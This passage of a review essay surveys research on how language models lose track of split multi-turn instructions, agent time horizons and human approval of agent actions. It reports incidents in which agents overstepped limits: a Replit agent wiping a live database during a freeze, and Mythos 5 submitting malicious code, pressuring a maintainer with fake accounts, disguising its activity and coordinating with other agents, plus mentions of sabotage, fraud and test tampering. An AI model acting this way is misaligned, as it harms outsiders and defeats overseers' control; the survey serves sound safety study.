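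Other work gives some evidence that models learn more from an example than the behaviour it visibly shows. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied unwanted habits that models pick up from training examples written by another model, including blackmail in the same kind of scenario and confusion about the date. Removing the examples that displayed a habit worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples left the habit in place, while having a different model write the answers removed it. Engels and Nanda do not yet know which features of the examples carry the habit. More encouragingly, researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in 2026 that teaching a model its specification first improves how later alignment training carries over to new situations.

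At the end of that year, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from a model's explanations whether it acts on the reasons it was taught.

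His caution does not apply to every kind of training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on larger models. But somebody had already built a way to measure each fault. A developer who does not yet know how a model will misread people's requests has no such measure to train against.

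Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward if its training encouraged that, a limit that applies directly to the shop's website. A model could learn an excellent explanation of why nobody should alter a test to hide a fault, then spend the rest of its training on programming tasks where altering the test earns full reward. Its developers would have to fix those tasks as well.

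## Tests that spread one task over several turns

People rarely put everything they want into one message. The programmer with the failing delivery test might ask for a correction, mention that the threshold changed last week, then tell the agent to leave the phone version alone. Most tests of language models still give the model a complete request and score one response. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the same request arrives bit by bit. The paper was first released in May 2025 and won a best paper award in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the project's code page (Microsoft, *Lost in Conversation*, 2026).

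### One instruction in five pieces

The researchers started with test questions that had known answers. In one, Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds the sister, the hourly rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers after the rate and target are given, but before the melting is mentioned, will answer three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

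A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever piece best fitted the tested model's last reply. If the tested model asked whether any snowballs melted, the simulated user could tell it. The tested model was not told that more information was coming. The system checked each answer the model proposed, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. The model therefore got several attempts and credit for the best one, but it had only one attempt when given the complete instruction at once.

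Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising sets of documents. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions, and each model tried each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. Scores fell by an average of 39% of their original value. For example, GPT-4.1 fell from 97 to 73 on Python functions and from 93 to 46 on database queries.

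Splitting an instruction also means rewording it, so the researchers ran a control in which the model received all the reworded pieces as a list in one message. Scores stayed at 95% of the original, which rules out the rewording as the main cause of the drop in multi-turn scores. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction across two turns was enough to cause a large drop.

### Good runs and bad runs

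A language model partly chooses its words at random, so it can solve a problem in one run and fail in the next. Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each instruction to calculate two measures, which they then averaged over all the instructions:

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is how much worse it does on a bad one. Suppose one system scores 60 every time, and another scores 90 six times in ten and 15 the other four times. Both average 60, but the steady system has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0, while the erratic one has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 75. Somebody who can recognise a bad answer and try again might prefer the erratic system, but the steady one would be safer for anyone who has to act on the first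 answer.

When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's scores dropped from 82 to 71 on its good runs and from 68 to 24 on its bad runs. The more capable models were more reliable when given complete instructions, but all the models were about equally unreliable when the instructions were split.

The result shows that a model could usually still solve the problem on some runs, not that its ability was almost intact. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and on those a model that passes nine runs in ten has the same aptitude score, 100, as one that passes five in ten. The whole difference between them counts as unreliability. A user who sees only one run will experience the increased unreliability as a model that has become worse at the task.

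### An early guess that stays

The models seem to have failed because they built on their first attempt instead of starting again. In the Python and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first proposed an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Missing information does not explain the lower final scores, because the models that answered early could answer again once they had every piece of the instruction. Even correct Python functions were 27% longer on average when the instruction had come in pieces, as though the model had patched an old solution.

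The models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest turn and 8% each to those from the second and third. Longer replies tended to score lower on five of the six tasks, probably because they contained more assumptions. The two models that reasoned at length before answering lost as much performance as the others.

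This resembles the copier's garden path, in which a user loaded one page instead of three and everything afterwards seemed to confirm that this was right. In both cases an early misreading went unnoticed and later steps depended on it. But the copier could not detect the missing pages, and Suchman attributed its trouble mainly to how little the machine could perceive. The language model has all the evidence it needs by the end of the conversation, including the correction about melting snowballs, which it can read as easily as it could in a complete instruction. It still does not use that evidence to undo its guess.

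### Repeating the request

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had said. In one, each new message repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listed everything again. The average scores on four tasks were:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 87 | 93 |
| Instruction in pieces | 50 | 59 |
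| Pieces, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 62 | 65 |
| Pieces, followed by a full list at the end | 67 | 77 |

Both methods helped, but neither raised scores to the level reached with complete instructions. The final list is also hard to use because nobody knows which message will be the last. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its score by about one point. Reducing the randomness in the models' choice of words also did little for split instructions. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 18 to 3 with complete instructions but was still about 30 with split ones, because a small difference in an early reply changes the rest of the conversation. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to collect all their requirements into one message, then paste that message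 into a new chat.

### A mismatch of intent

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation that puts less blame on the models. It argues that a model in a long conversation can still do the task as well but misjudges what the user wants. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model fills any gap with what a typical user would want. When the user carries on without objecting, the model takes this as approval. The simulated users, whom the paper calls "lazy", hardly ever object.

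They express this by dividing success into two parts, working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum is over everything the user might want. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% on four tasks when given complete instructions and 48.5% when the instructions were split over several turns. If it still carried out 91% of the requests it understood, and never got the right answer after misunderstanding one, then it understood the request in about 53% of the split conversations.

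To fix this, the researchers put another model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant sees only that request. The researchers had a model compare failed conversations with complete versions of the same instructions and write a few general rules for the mediator. One rule was to take facts only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. On GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the average score by 20 points, while a summary of the conversation added 1 point and a system for storing facts about the user added 3.

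The results show that rewriting helps, but they do not establish why. Liu and colleagues argue that bigger models and better training cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks information the model needs. That information is missing after the first message, but the simulated user has revealed all of it by the last. When Laban and colleagues put the same pieces in a list, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction. The list differed from the conversation mainly in omitting the model's own earlier replies. The mediator removes those replies too, so its success fits an over-reliance on first attempts at least as well as it fits a mismatch of intent.

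The mediator would have more to do in a real conversation. Laban and colleagues wrote their pieces to make sense in any order, but a real user might send a message like "yes, the second one", which makes no sense if the assistant's reply before it is simply deleted.

There is also evidence that training can help. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used each model as its own teacher. They first trained it to ask or wait when information was missing, then adjusted its final answer in a split conversation to match what the original model would say given all the pieces in one message. On arithmetic, this closed between 75% and 100% of the gap in five fairly small models. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, narrowed the gap in 13 models without retraining them, by having a program condense the chat history in the background.

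### Newer models and rejected proposals

Newer models have improved unevenly. Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average accuracy loss fell from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

The most recent results come from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, who tested eight models in September 2026. They used 414 instructions from the original experiment, and scored only the last response. The average was 91.7% with a complete request and 55.4% with a split one. They also studied users who consider a change and then drop it. A user working out the cost of four bags might ask about buying two instead and then decide to stay with four. The correct answer is then the same as if nobody had mentioned two. These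 are the percentages for two of the newest models:

| | Complete request | Split over turns | Split, with a rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, code | 97 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, code | 96 | 93 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, arithmetic | 95 | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, arithmetic | 95 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, database queries | 94 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, database queries | 94 | 43 | 36 |
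| Claude Sonnet 5, software commands | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, software commands | 87 | 41 | 34 |

Both models' scores fell only slightly on code but by around half on database queries and software commands. The researchers suggest that developers' recent work on coding assistants may have helped. If so, training can reduce the weakness, but improvement on one kind of task does not necessarily carry over to others.

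Across the eight models, a rejected change lowered the average for split requests by 8 points. When a model failed only if the conversation included a rejected change, its answer contained the rejected content about 60% of the time, as if the user had wanted everything they mentioned. Even two harmless clarifying questions from the user lowered the average by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's score on code from 88 to 58. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures may be out of date.

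The size of the drop also depends on what the system does. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with systems that look up documents before answering factual questions. Splitting the question lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average and raised unreliability by 47%. Repeating the earlier messages nearly closed the gap for some of these systems, but had not done so for language models alone.

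### Finding the task behind a vague request

In all these experiments, the user supplies the missing details whether or not the model asks for them. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the model to ask for them. The model receives a vague request and can question a simulated user for up to 15 turns before it commits to a task.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of decisions made when something important is hidden. For example, a doctor cannot see a disease directly but can order tests. Each result makes some diseases more likely and others less, and at some point the doctor has to stop testing and begin treatment. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. In this experiment, the task the user has in mind is hidden. The model observes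 only the conversation, and can either ask another question or go ahead.

In one example, the user wants a particular toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy." After each turn, the researchers asked the model in a separate conversation to rank 15 possible tasks, one of which was correct. This let them track its best guess without showing it the options during the exchange. Picking at random would succeed about 7% of the time. With the vaguest requests, the 14 models on average ranked the right task first in 22% of cases for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computing tasks. On the computing tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61%, while the smallest GPT-5.4 model reached 7%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it as low as possible, so these figures may underestimate what the models can do.

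Fifty people then took the model's place, each questioning the simulated user about one of five products. The requests in this test were more specific. The people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the typical one. With so few people and products, the gap with the best model could be chance, but the gap with the typical model is less likely to be. The researchers then gave the models the conversations that people had conducted and asked them to guess the product, and the typical model's success rate rose to 49.5%. The models could evidently identify the product from good answers, but they had not asked the questions needed to get them.

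The researchers tried training on one small model, and it helped. The model's success rate on vague shopping requests rose from 15.2% to 19.6% when it imitated good examples, and to 23.6% when it was rewarded for identifying the task in few turns. The share of cases in which it was wrong but confident changed more, falling from 53% before training to 19% with the reward. Low confidence gives a model a reason to check before it spends the user's money, even if it has not yet worked out what the user wants.

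The set-up assumes that one correct task exists from the start and that the simulated user moves gradually towards it. This suits somebody who wants a toy and has trouble describing it, but not the programmer in the earlier example. That programmer had not yet decided how to handle orders of exactly £50, so there was no settled task for a model to find.

### Conduct over a long exchange

Most of these tests check whether the final answer is right. Developers also want to know whether a model behaves as intended throughout an exchange, for instance by following standing instructions, admitting doubt and not changing what the user has told it to leave alone. A common method is to prepare conversations with several turns, or have one model play the user, and then have another model grade the replies against written criteria. Gupta and Siegel's *MultiChallenge Update* describes one such test,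 which checks whether a model still follows an instruction from an earlier turn, uses what the user has mentioned, avoids contradicting itself and keeps track of successive versions of a text. Gupta and Siegel had to revise about 54 tasks that were too ambiguous, and they replaced the grading model with one that agreed better with human graders.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), another test of long dialogues, reports a failure that a check of memory alone would miss. Grok 4.5 remembered that a user had a cat and knew that lilies are poisonous to cats, but it still recommended other flowers that are poisonous to them. No model did well in the category called "action suppression", where scores fell between 50% and 65%, the narrowest range of the six categories.

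The split-instruction experiments suggest that a model's lapses are not independent, because models build on what they have already said. If so, a developer can't predict a model's behavior in a long conversation from single responses. For example, if lapses were independent, a model that ignored a standing instruction in 1% of its replies would do so at least once in about 40% of conversations with 50 replies. Without independence, a developer who measured the 1% would not know whether the lapses were scattered across many conversations or concentrated in a few that went badly wrong.

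In the available comparisons, single-turn results only partly predict behaviour over several turns. In Dai and colleagues' shopping test, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when they knew the task. When they had to question the user first, their scores for how highly they ranked the right task ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. In the other two settings, skill at the task explained 43% and 50% of the differences between models. How soon a model went ahead was consistent across settings. The GPT-5.4 models did so after one to three turns in every setting, while one Qwen model took six to nine.

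In Lachenmaier and colleagues' arithmetic test, too, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about equally good first replies but responded very differently to "Are you sure?", a difference nobody could have predicted from the first replies. Similarly, Handa and Azad found that the document-search method that did best on complete questions was the one whose performance dropped the most when the questions came in pieces.

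Some evidence is more favourable to short tests. For example, the training methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's AI agents found also worked in longer conversations. A short test can therefore help a developer improve a model's behaviour, but only a longer one can show whether the improvement lasts.

The mistake with rejected changes also matters more when the model can act. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, suggests deleting the old drafts, and then says to leave them. An agent that still follows the suggestion will delete files the user told it to keep. A test in which the user gives one clear instruction and never changes it could not detect this mistake.

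### Simulated users and cheaper tests

One objection is that people do not behave like the simulated users. Few people would explain a snowball fight in five separate messages. Laban and colleagues accept that their conversations are not representative of real ones and describe the experiment as a stress test. They read a sample of the conversations and judged about 98% valid, but this shows only that the simulation worked as intended, not that people would behave the same way.

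They think the test probably underestimates the problem, because real users also change their minds, misunderstand terms and give up. But real users can also say that an answer is wrong, which these simulated users rarely did. Someone who reads that Jay needs three hours may well reply, "You've forgotten the melting." Because the test mostly leaves out such repair, it could make models look worse than they are in use. Without comparable recordings of people, it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

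Dai and colleagues checked this more directly by replacing the simulated user with real people. Three models identified the right product 41% of the time with people and 42% with the simulation, in conversations of about the same length. This is reassuring for specific requests, but the people were describing things they had already decided on, so the check provides little evidence about users who are still making up their minds. They also found that changing the simulated user's design changed the scores, which makes the comparisons between models more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

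*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) offers another solution, using series of questions that real patients asked. GPT-5's answers scored 75 out of 100 on the first question and 59 on the next, and every other model tested also got worse. GPT-5 remained ahead of GPT-4o, but its lead shrank from 17 points to about 9 by the third question. The scores may have fallen because the later questions were harder. The questions were also recorded beforehand, so they don't change with the tested model's answers.

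Single-turn tests are cheaper than multi-turn tests, anyone can repeat them, and two laboratories that use the same questions can compare their results directly. Cost matters less than repeatability. Laban and colleagues estimate that their multi-turn simulations cost about $5,000, or two and a half cents per conversation, plus about three hours of human checking for every 100 instructions. Multi-turn tests are hard to repeat because two conversations that begin alike soon diverge, and a company may withdraw the model that plays the user. Evaluators can deal with the divergence by running each conversation several times, which also lets them measure unreliability. They need the single-turn score as well, to tell a model that fails only when the task is spread over several turns from one that could never do it.

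A cheaper compromise is to save a conversation up to some point and score only the next reply. Every model then gets the same history. But most will be continuing from another model's replies, so the test cannot show whether a model would have made the bad early guess itself.

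## Agents that work for hours without a reply

In the tests with split instructions, the user replies after every answer. An agent with a large job may make hundreds of decisions before anyone replies, and a misreading at the start can affect all of them. The interactional account of alignment holds that people and systems produce, maintain and repair alignment in their exchanges, and that developers cannot build it into the system beforehand. Agents that work alone for hours are a hard case for this account because they have few such exchanges.

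### Alignment as something people do with a system

Much of the account's vocabulary comes from research on human-computer interaction. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) start from a change in how people use software. Users of older software pick each operation, such as deleting a word, whereas users of modern AI systems describe a result and leave the system to find the operations. The user and the system then have to agree on what to produce (specification alignment) and how to produce it (process alignment), and the user has to be able to check and understand the result (evaluation alignment).

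Terry and colleagues give the example of a user who types "Write a TODO app". The assistant might first reply with a short description that the user can correct, such as a JavaScript app that lets people add and delete items. It might then list the libraries it would use, and finally supply commented code that the user can try out safely. Terry and colleagues focus on what users can do while using a system and leave AI safety and deceptive AI outside their scope, though other researchers have since applied their scheme to agents that act in the world.

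People also adapt to the systems they use. Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers and described alignment as a loop in which people and AI systems adjust to each other. Long and Chilton give the example of a traveller who, after several good bookings, stops checking the full itinerary and reads only the agent's summary. They do not count every such adjustment as alignment. A traveller can also adapt wrongly, for example by expecting the agent to remember an airport preference it has not saved.

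Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, express the contrast with ordinary training mathematically. Preference training looks for a model whose single responses score well:

maximise the average of r(x, y)

Here x is a prompt, y is the response and r is the reward. Chen and colleagues propose scoring the whole exchange:

maximise the average of Σ r(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ; everything before step t)

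The sum covers every step, where xₜ is the situation, hₜ is what the person does and aₜ is what the AI system does. Suppose a developer likes an assistant's confident answers so much that they stop checking them. Each answer may score well individually, but the finished code could be full of mistakes nobody looked for. A question or an admission of doubt might please the developer less at the time but lead to better code. Chen and colleagues drew on a workshop with 70 participants to propose a programme of research, so nobody yet knows how well a model trained this way would behave.

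Long and Chilton combine these ideas by defining alignment as the continuing process in which people and AI systems "develop, maintain, and repair shared understanding, appropriate agency, and calibrated reliance". The name SPEAR stands for Terry and colleagues' specification, process and evaluation, plus adaptation (what an agent carries over from earlier jobs) and recalibration (how people revise their expectations of it). In these terms, the agent that paid with the wrong card failed on process and evaluation but not on specification.

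### Helping, measuring and consisting

Supporters of the account make claims of different strengths and often move between them. The mildest claim is that a system will do more of what people want if it asks questions, reports what it has done and accepts corrections. The experiments with chatbots and clarifying questions support this, provided the questions are good.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, that nobody can measure alignment without studying interaction. They imagine two hospitals using the same model to advise on drugs. In one, the model answers a doctor's question directly. In the other, surrounding software makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two products behave very differently, but no test of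 the model alone could distinguish them. In general, behaviour depends on the model, the software around it and who is using it for what.

Vishwarupe and colleagues had two coders examine 16 tests used to evaluate AI systems and found that none scored whether a response helps the user check it. In their experiment with three models and 180 transcripts, the same instruction to support checking raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but left another's unchanged.

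Their argument shows that a model's score does not establish how a product built on it will behave. Watching the product may not be enough either, since its good behaviour might come from the surrounding software or from the situations that happened to come up. Their experiment also gives a reason to keep testing models, because the same software worked with one model and failed with another.

The strongest claim is that alignment consists in interaction, as Long and Chilton's definition implies. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) instead defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given", a standard that a model could meet with no person present.

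The programmer who had not decided about orders of exactly £50 gives the strong claim some support, since the agent had no settled intention to match. But Chen and colleagues' formula counts against the claim. Even on their proposal, training changes the model's policy, its tendency to act in one way or another given everything that has happened so far. Whether the exchange goes well therefore depends partly on a tendency the model already had.

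### How long a job an agent can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures jobs by how long a skilled person would take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of job it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

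The trend is more certain than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour figure has an error of that size, the true value could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

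A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the work would take a person, and an agent may finish it much faster. Somebody may come back to several days' worth of finished work that, at the limit of the model's ability, has an even chance of having failed.

### What people do while the agent works

Most real runs at the start of 2026 were far shorter than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted over 45 minutes in early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

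People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs, where more goes wrong.

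Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. The chatbots in Shaikh and colleagues' logs hardly ever asked for clarification, so training or product design can evidently change how often a system asks. About 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons, and acknowledges that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

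Later figures on approval are less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. People can see from a plan where a job is going, which is hard to judge from one command among dozens.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the testers saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after answering 50 requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

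Chen and colleagues say that a person and an AI system complement each other when they do better together than either would alone. The testers and the automated check barely meet this standard. The testers refused 6 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people might do better with their own code. But in real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was also more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automated check (2.4%), although the people who chose each method may have differed in other ways.

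In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. The check blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and prompts the user to take over after three blocks in a row. Anthropic benefits if customers let its agent run for longer, but its figures make it hard to argue that more turns always mean more alignment, because every request for permission gave the user a turn and most users clicked "yes".

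### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By Lemkin's public account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his explicit permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

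The instruction was very clear. People might disagree about whether a freeze allows someone to fix a typo in a comment, but both the literal wording and the intent of this one ruled out deleting live data.

The agent also had the information it needed, since Lemkin's order was in the text it was working from. When he asked what had happened, it acknowledged the order and wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". That explanation is no better evidence of what went on inside the model than an agent's task list is. It may be what a person would write after such a mistake.

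Lemkin had been exchanging messages with the agent for days and had complained repeatedly about other faults, such as invented data. But nothing made the agent wait between choosing the command and running it, when Lemkin needed a chance to respond. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate live databases from those used in development and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

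### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a more serious incident on July 28, 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. In ten runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with its model Mythos 5.

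In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure one of the project's maintainers into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The trouble here began because UK AISI told the agent to solve the exercise without also telling it to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. The institute explains that it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the intended limits. But agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

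It is harder to establish what the agent could tell about its situation. Exercises like this often include simulated people and services, so a model could reasonably wonder whether the project was part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the agent.

A model can read only so much text at once, so during a long job an agent periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

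After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The extra facts therefore changed only what the model said, while a plain prohibition changed what it did in most cases. This gives some support to developers who prefer explicit instructions to relying on a model's judgement. But the model still ignored the prohibition one time in eight, which is not very reassuring, since an employee who did the same would soon be fired.

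Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the target was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing the task, though they lack direct evidence about the training. The students in Garfinkel's counselling experiment also fitted whatever they received into a pattern they had assumed, but their pattern, unlike the models', did not permit an attack.

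Other models had similar faults. Six of the seven compared in this experiment often attacked even when they said, in answer to a separate question, that attacking would harm real people. For some models, this gap was smaller when the researchers worded the question differently. The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% and 0% respectively. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real exercise. The later Claude models more often recognised that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain if a model did not suspect a test.

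The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and people at the institute could have stepped in at many points between then and July 28, but nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The security team noticed only because the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed the agent's activity, found the malicious code and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

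### What a good conversation can hide

Critics of the interactional account can argue from this incident that a smooth conversation may hide a bad disposition. Someone who gave Mythos 5 enough information and then asked it about the maintainer would usually have received the right answer. The conversation would have shown the ordinary signs of mutual understanding, but the model would then have gone back to work and attacked. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe other cases in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

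A defender can fairly reply that answering questions about a job is different from doing it, and that the account concerns how a system behaves throughout the work. This strengthens the case for testing systems over long tasks. But the experiment exposed the fault by letting the model take many actions with no person replying, so it supports observing whole runs more than observing conversations. The attacks also continued in sample after sample, whatever the researchers told the model about the maintainer, so they seem to come more from a tendency in the model than from any particular exchange.

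Another criticism is that the people an agent harms may have no part in the conversation. Long and Chilton's definition mentions people and AI systems, but nearly all their examples concern a user and their agent. A swindler and an obliging agent could understand each other perfectly while defrauding someone else. Defenders might say that "appropriate agency" rules this out, but that defence relies on a standard from outside the exchange.

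Letting people outside the test reply does not solve the problem either. When somebody publicly objected to the code, the agent treated the objection as an obstacle to get around. Some agents in the exercise also coordinated with each other without human involvement. One left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

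The last objection is that repair may come too late. The flight may have left by the time the traveller sees the charge on a card statement.

### Building in a reply

Defenders answer that designers can create turns in a long job that would otherwise have none. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DoubleAgents*, a system for organising a series of university talks. They cite Suchman's view of plans as resources, and designed the system's rules so that users could revise them as situations arose.

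In the main example, a student called Lee wants four speakers for four dates. The agent proposes asking all four when they are free, and shows which rule it is following. Lee approves the plan and corrects the draft emails. One speaker asks to give her talk by video, which none of the rules covers, so the agent stops and asks Lee. He allows it, and the system saves his decision as a new rule. Lee does all this first in a simulation, where a day passes in a minute or two and mistakes in the emails don't reach real professors.

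Long and colleagues tested the system with ten people over two days and in three real projects. Participants became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the agent more, but still wanted control when something unexpected came up. The study is small, and greater reliance is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

Defenders also recommend stops before certain actions, logs that people can read, and steps that people can reverse. These would not all have helped equally in the three cases:

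| | The wrong card | The deleted database | The attack on the software project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan beforehand | Little help, because the agent found out about the expired account only while booking | Little help, unless the plan had mentioned the deletion | Little help, unless the agent had already planned to go outside the test |
| A stop before certain actions | The user chooses how to pay | Lemkin refuses the command | Staff refuse the first fake account |
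| A log that people can read | The user learns which card the agent used | Lemkin learns which command it ran | Staff found the attack quickly once an alert made them look |
| Steps that people can reverse | Possibly, if the airline allows cancellation | Lemkin recovered the data | Nobody can unsend a message to a stranger |

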